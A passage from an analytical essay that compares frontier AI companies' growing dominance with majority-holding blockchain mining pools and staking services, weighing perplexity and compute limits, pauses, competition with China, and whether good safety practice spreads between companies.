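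Companies could also manipulate their scores. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good, especially alongside other measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly considers pretraining loss (another way of expressing perplexity) an excellent research tool but says that a complete system of limits would have to make up for the measure's weaknesses.

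Limits based on computing power have become less reliable. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Vladimir Nesov replied that, given the word "most", the largest models could still have used more. California's law may therefore still cover Anthropic. But a company that learned to train as efficiently could build very capable models without reaching the threshold.

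A limit on research would also need a definition of research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every activity correctly, so they prefer to count unclear cases as capabilities research. This is sensible, because a company near its limit would be tempted to describe them as safety research.

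Even people with access to the same private data can disagree about whether a company has crossed a line. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. GHash.IO's critics disagreed about how much luck had affected its share of blocks and over what period to measure that share, but they agreed that the threshold was half of the hashrate.

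### Does a lead help to build a bigger lead?

An AI developer can use its best model to help build the next one, which may be a much greater advantage than the cheaper electricity and machine discounts a large mining business gets. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

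In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, fewer competitors can survive when returns to size are stronger. If *α*, which measures those returns, were 1.5, at most three could survive. Above 2, the model has no stable outcome in which each competitor settles on a fixed investment, because each would want to invest either slightly more than the largest rival or nothing. Nobody has measured *α* for AI, and the model was not made for an industry whose rewards are growing. But it suggests why an AI company might spend enormous sums to avoid falling behind.

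Faster progress also makes a lead more valuable, even if the lead does not get longer. If two companies improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead, doubling both companies' speed doubles the gap between their current models. The follower still needs three months to match the leader's current model, but the leader can do much more in that time.

The main force against one AI developer's dominance is the spread of ideas. Researchers change jobs, companies publish results, and rivals study each other's products, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed so close. But the spread of ideas erodes a developer's lead more slowly than miners can shrink a pool by leaving it.

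### Is there time to correct a mistake?

Miners were able to end GHash.IO's majority after it had formed because the pool did not use it to attack anyone. A pool can block payments only while it keeps its majority, and other miners can include those payments afterwards. Merchants who ship goods and then lose the payment may never recover the money, but the damage is limited.

Some AI harms can also be reversed. A company can withdraw a faulty product, and its market share can fall as Lido's did. But nobody can reliably recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. Amodei fears a takeover of the internet that he estimates could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

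If the first serious failure is of this kind, pressure that begins only after people notice a problem will come too late. The blockchain record is most useful for the danger of a company gradually gaining customers and influence, because people can still respond while it happens.

### Would restraint give the lead to someone worse?

A company that holds back may be overtaken by a less careful one. Lido's defenders argued that exchanges would overtake Lido if it held back, but no exchange took its place. A leading AI company's rivals are better placed to overtake it, since the leading American companies are only months apart. Amodei also argues against pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

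But the leading AI developer would not make its rival's models more capable by stopping, whereas if Lido turned away 100 ether, another service could receive all 100. Suppose the leader would build a dangerous model in 12 months and its rival in 15. If the leader stops permanently, the rival builds the first dangerous model, three months later than the leader would have. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so the rival might slow down if the leader did, which would make the delay longer.

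By this reasoning, a pause shorter than the leader's lead does not let the rival get ahead. A longer pause can still be worthwhile if the rival is about as careful as the leader. Anthropic and OpenAI were close to level when Anthropic delayed its training by six weeks, so the delay could have put OpenAI in front. Outsiders have no clear evidence that an OpenAI lead would have been worse than an Anthropic one. In Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments, OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic.

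The argument is harder to answer when the rival is China. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

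Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mowshowitz, he also argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills on chip controls and related security. He and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. The United States may be able to slow down enough on its own if Amodei is right, whereas Lifland's view implies that no American company or government can make AI safe just by using up its lead.

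The displacement argument is weaker against a cap on a company's size. If a leading developer stopped accepting new business customers, those customers could go to competitors with similar models, which would spread power more evenly. The developer could reasonably object only if those competitors were more dangerous or if one of them was likely to become dominant instead. It would also lose revenue that it might have spent on safety, but that objection applies to any limit on its growth.

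### Does good practice spread between companies?

Amodei's answer to a commercial "race to the bottom" is a "Race to the Top." He argues that a company can attract recruits, and sometimes customers, by being responsible. It can also publish safety techniques for others to use and explain risks to the public so that oversight improves. He says this is different from building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He compares the effect of a Race to the Top to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it often happens without anyone saying so.

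His evidence from recruits is hard to check, but an exchange in late 2026 gives it some independent support. Mowshowitz records that when OpenAI published its perplexity scores in November, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and added that this was "More than Anthropic did!" About two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve, saying he was "responding in kind". Companies rarely release such data, so OpenAI's example probably influenced Anthropic's decision.

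In this case OpenAI set the example and Anthropic followed, so a company evidently does not have to be far ahead to influence the others. But disclosure is easier than restraint, and competition can also spread permissive practices. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave themselves permission to weaken safeguards if a rival did, and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms after OpenAI and xAI had.

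The incentives Amodei describes are weaker when a company would have to limit its own power. Employees who own shares gain when the company grows, and customers usually want the most capable model. They may reward a company for publishing its risks or giving evaluators access, but a promise to serve fewer people or earn less benefits them little. Even agreement on pace is difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman walked employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

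Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". If so, every company could copy them and the industry would still be unsafe. Amodei's support for legislation suggests that he does not expect the Race to the Top to be enough by itself either.

### How much can a few blockchains tell us?

The comparison rests on about ten operators, only four of which held more than 40 percent of a network. Those that promised restraint did so voluntarily, and those least likely to reach their limits had the least to lose by promising. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what a dominant company would do if someone persuaded it to make the same promise.

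The cases may also exaggerate how often dominance ends, because users and journalists wrote most about pools whose size they could see. AntPool's apparent influence over other pools' blocks lasted for years but attracted much less attention than GHash.IO's single day with a majority. Mining was also still concentrated after individual pools declined, with the top two holding about 48 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate in October 2026.

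None of these pools had an AI company's resources. New York Fed economists calculated that a group with 51 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate would have earned $734,400 a day in 2014. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 250 times as much. It can use its money to lobby, buy smaller companies or wait for public anger to fade.
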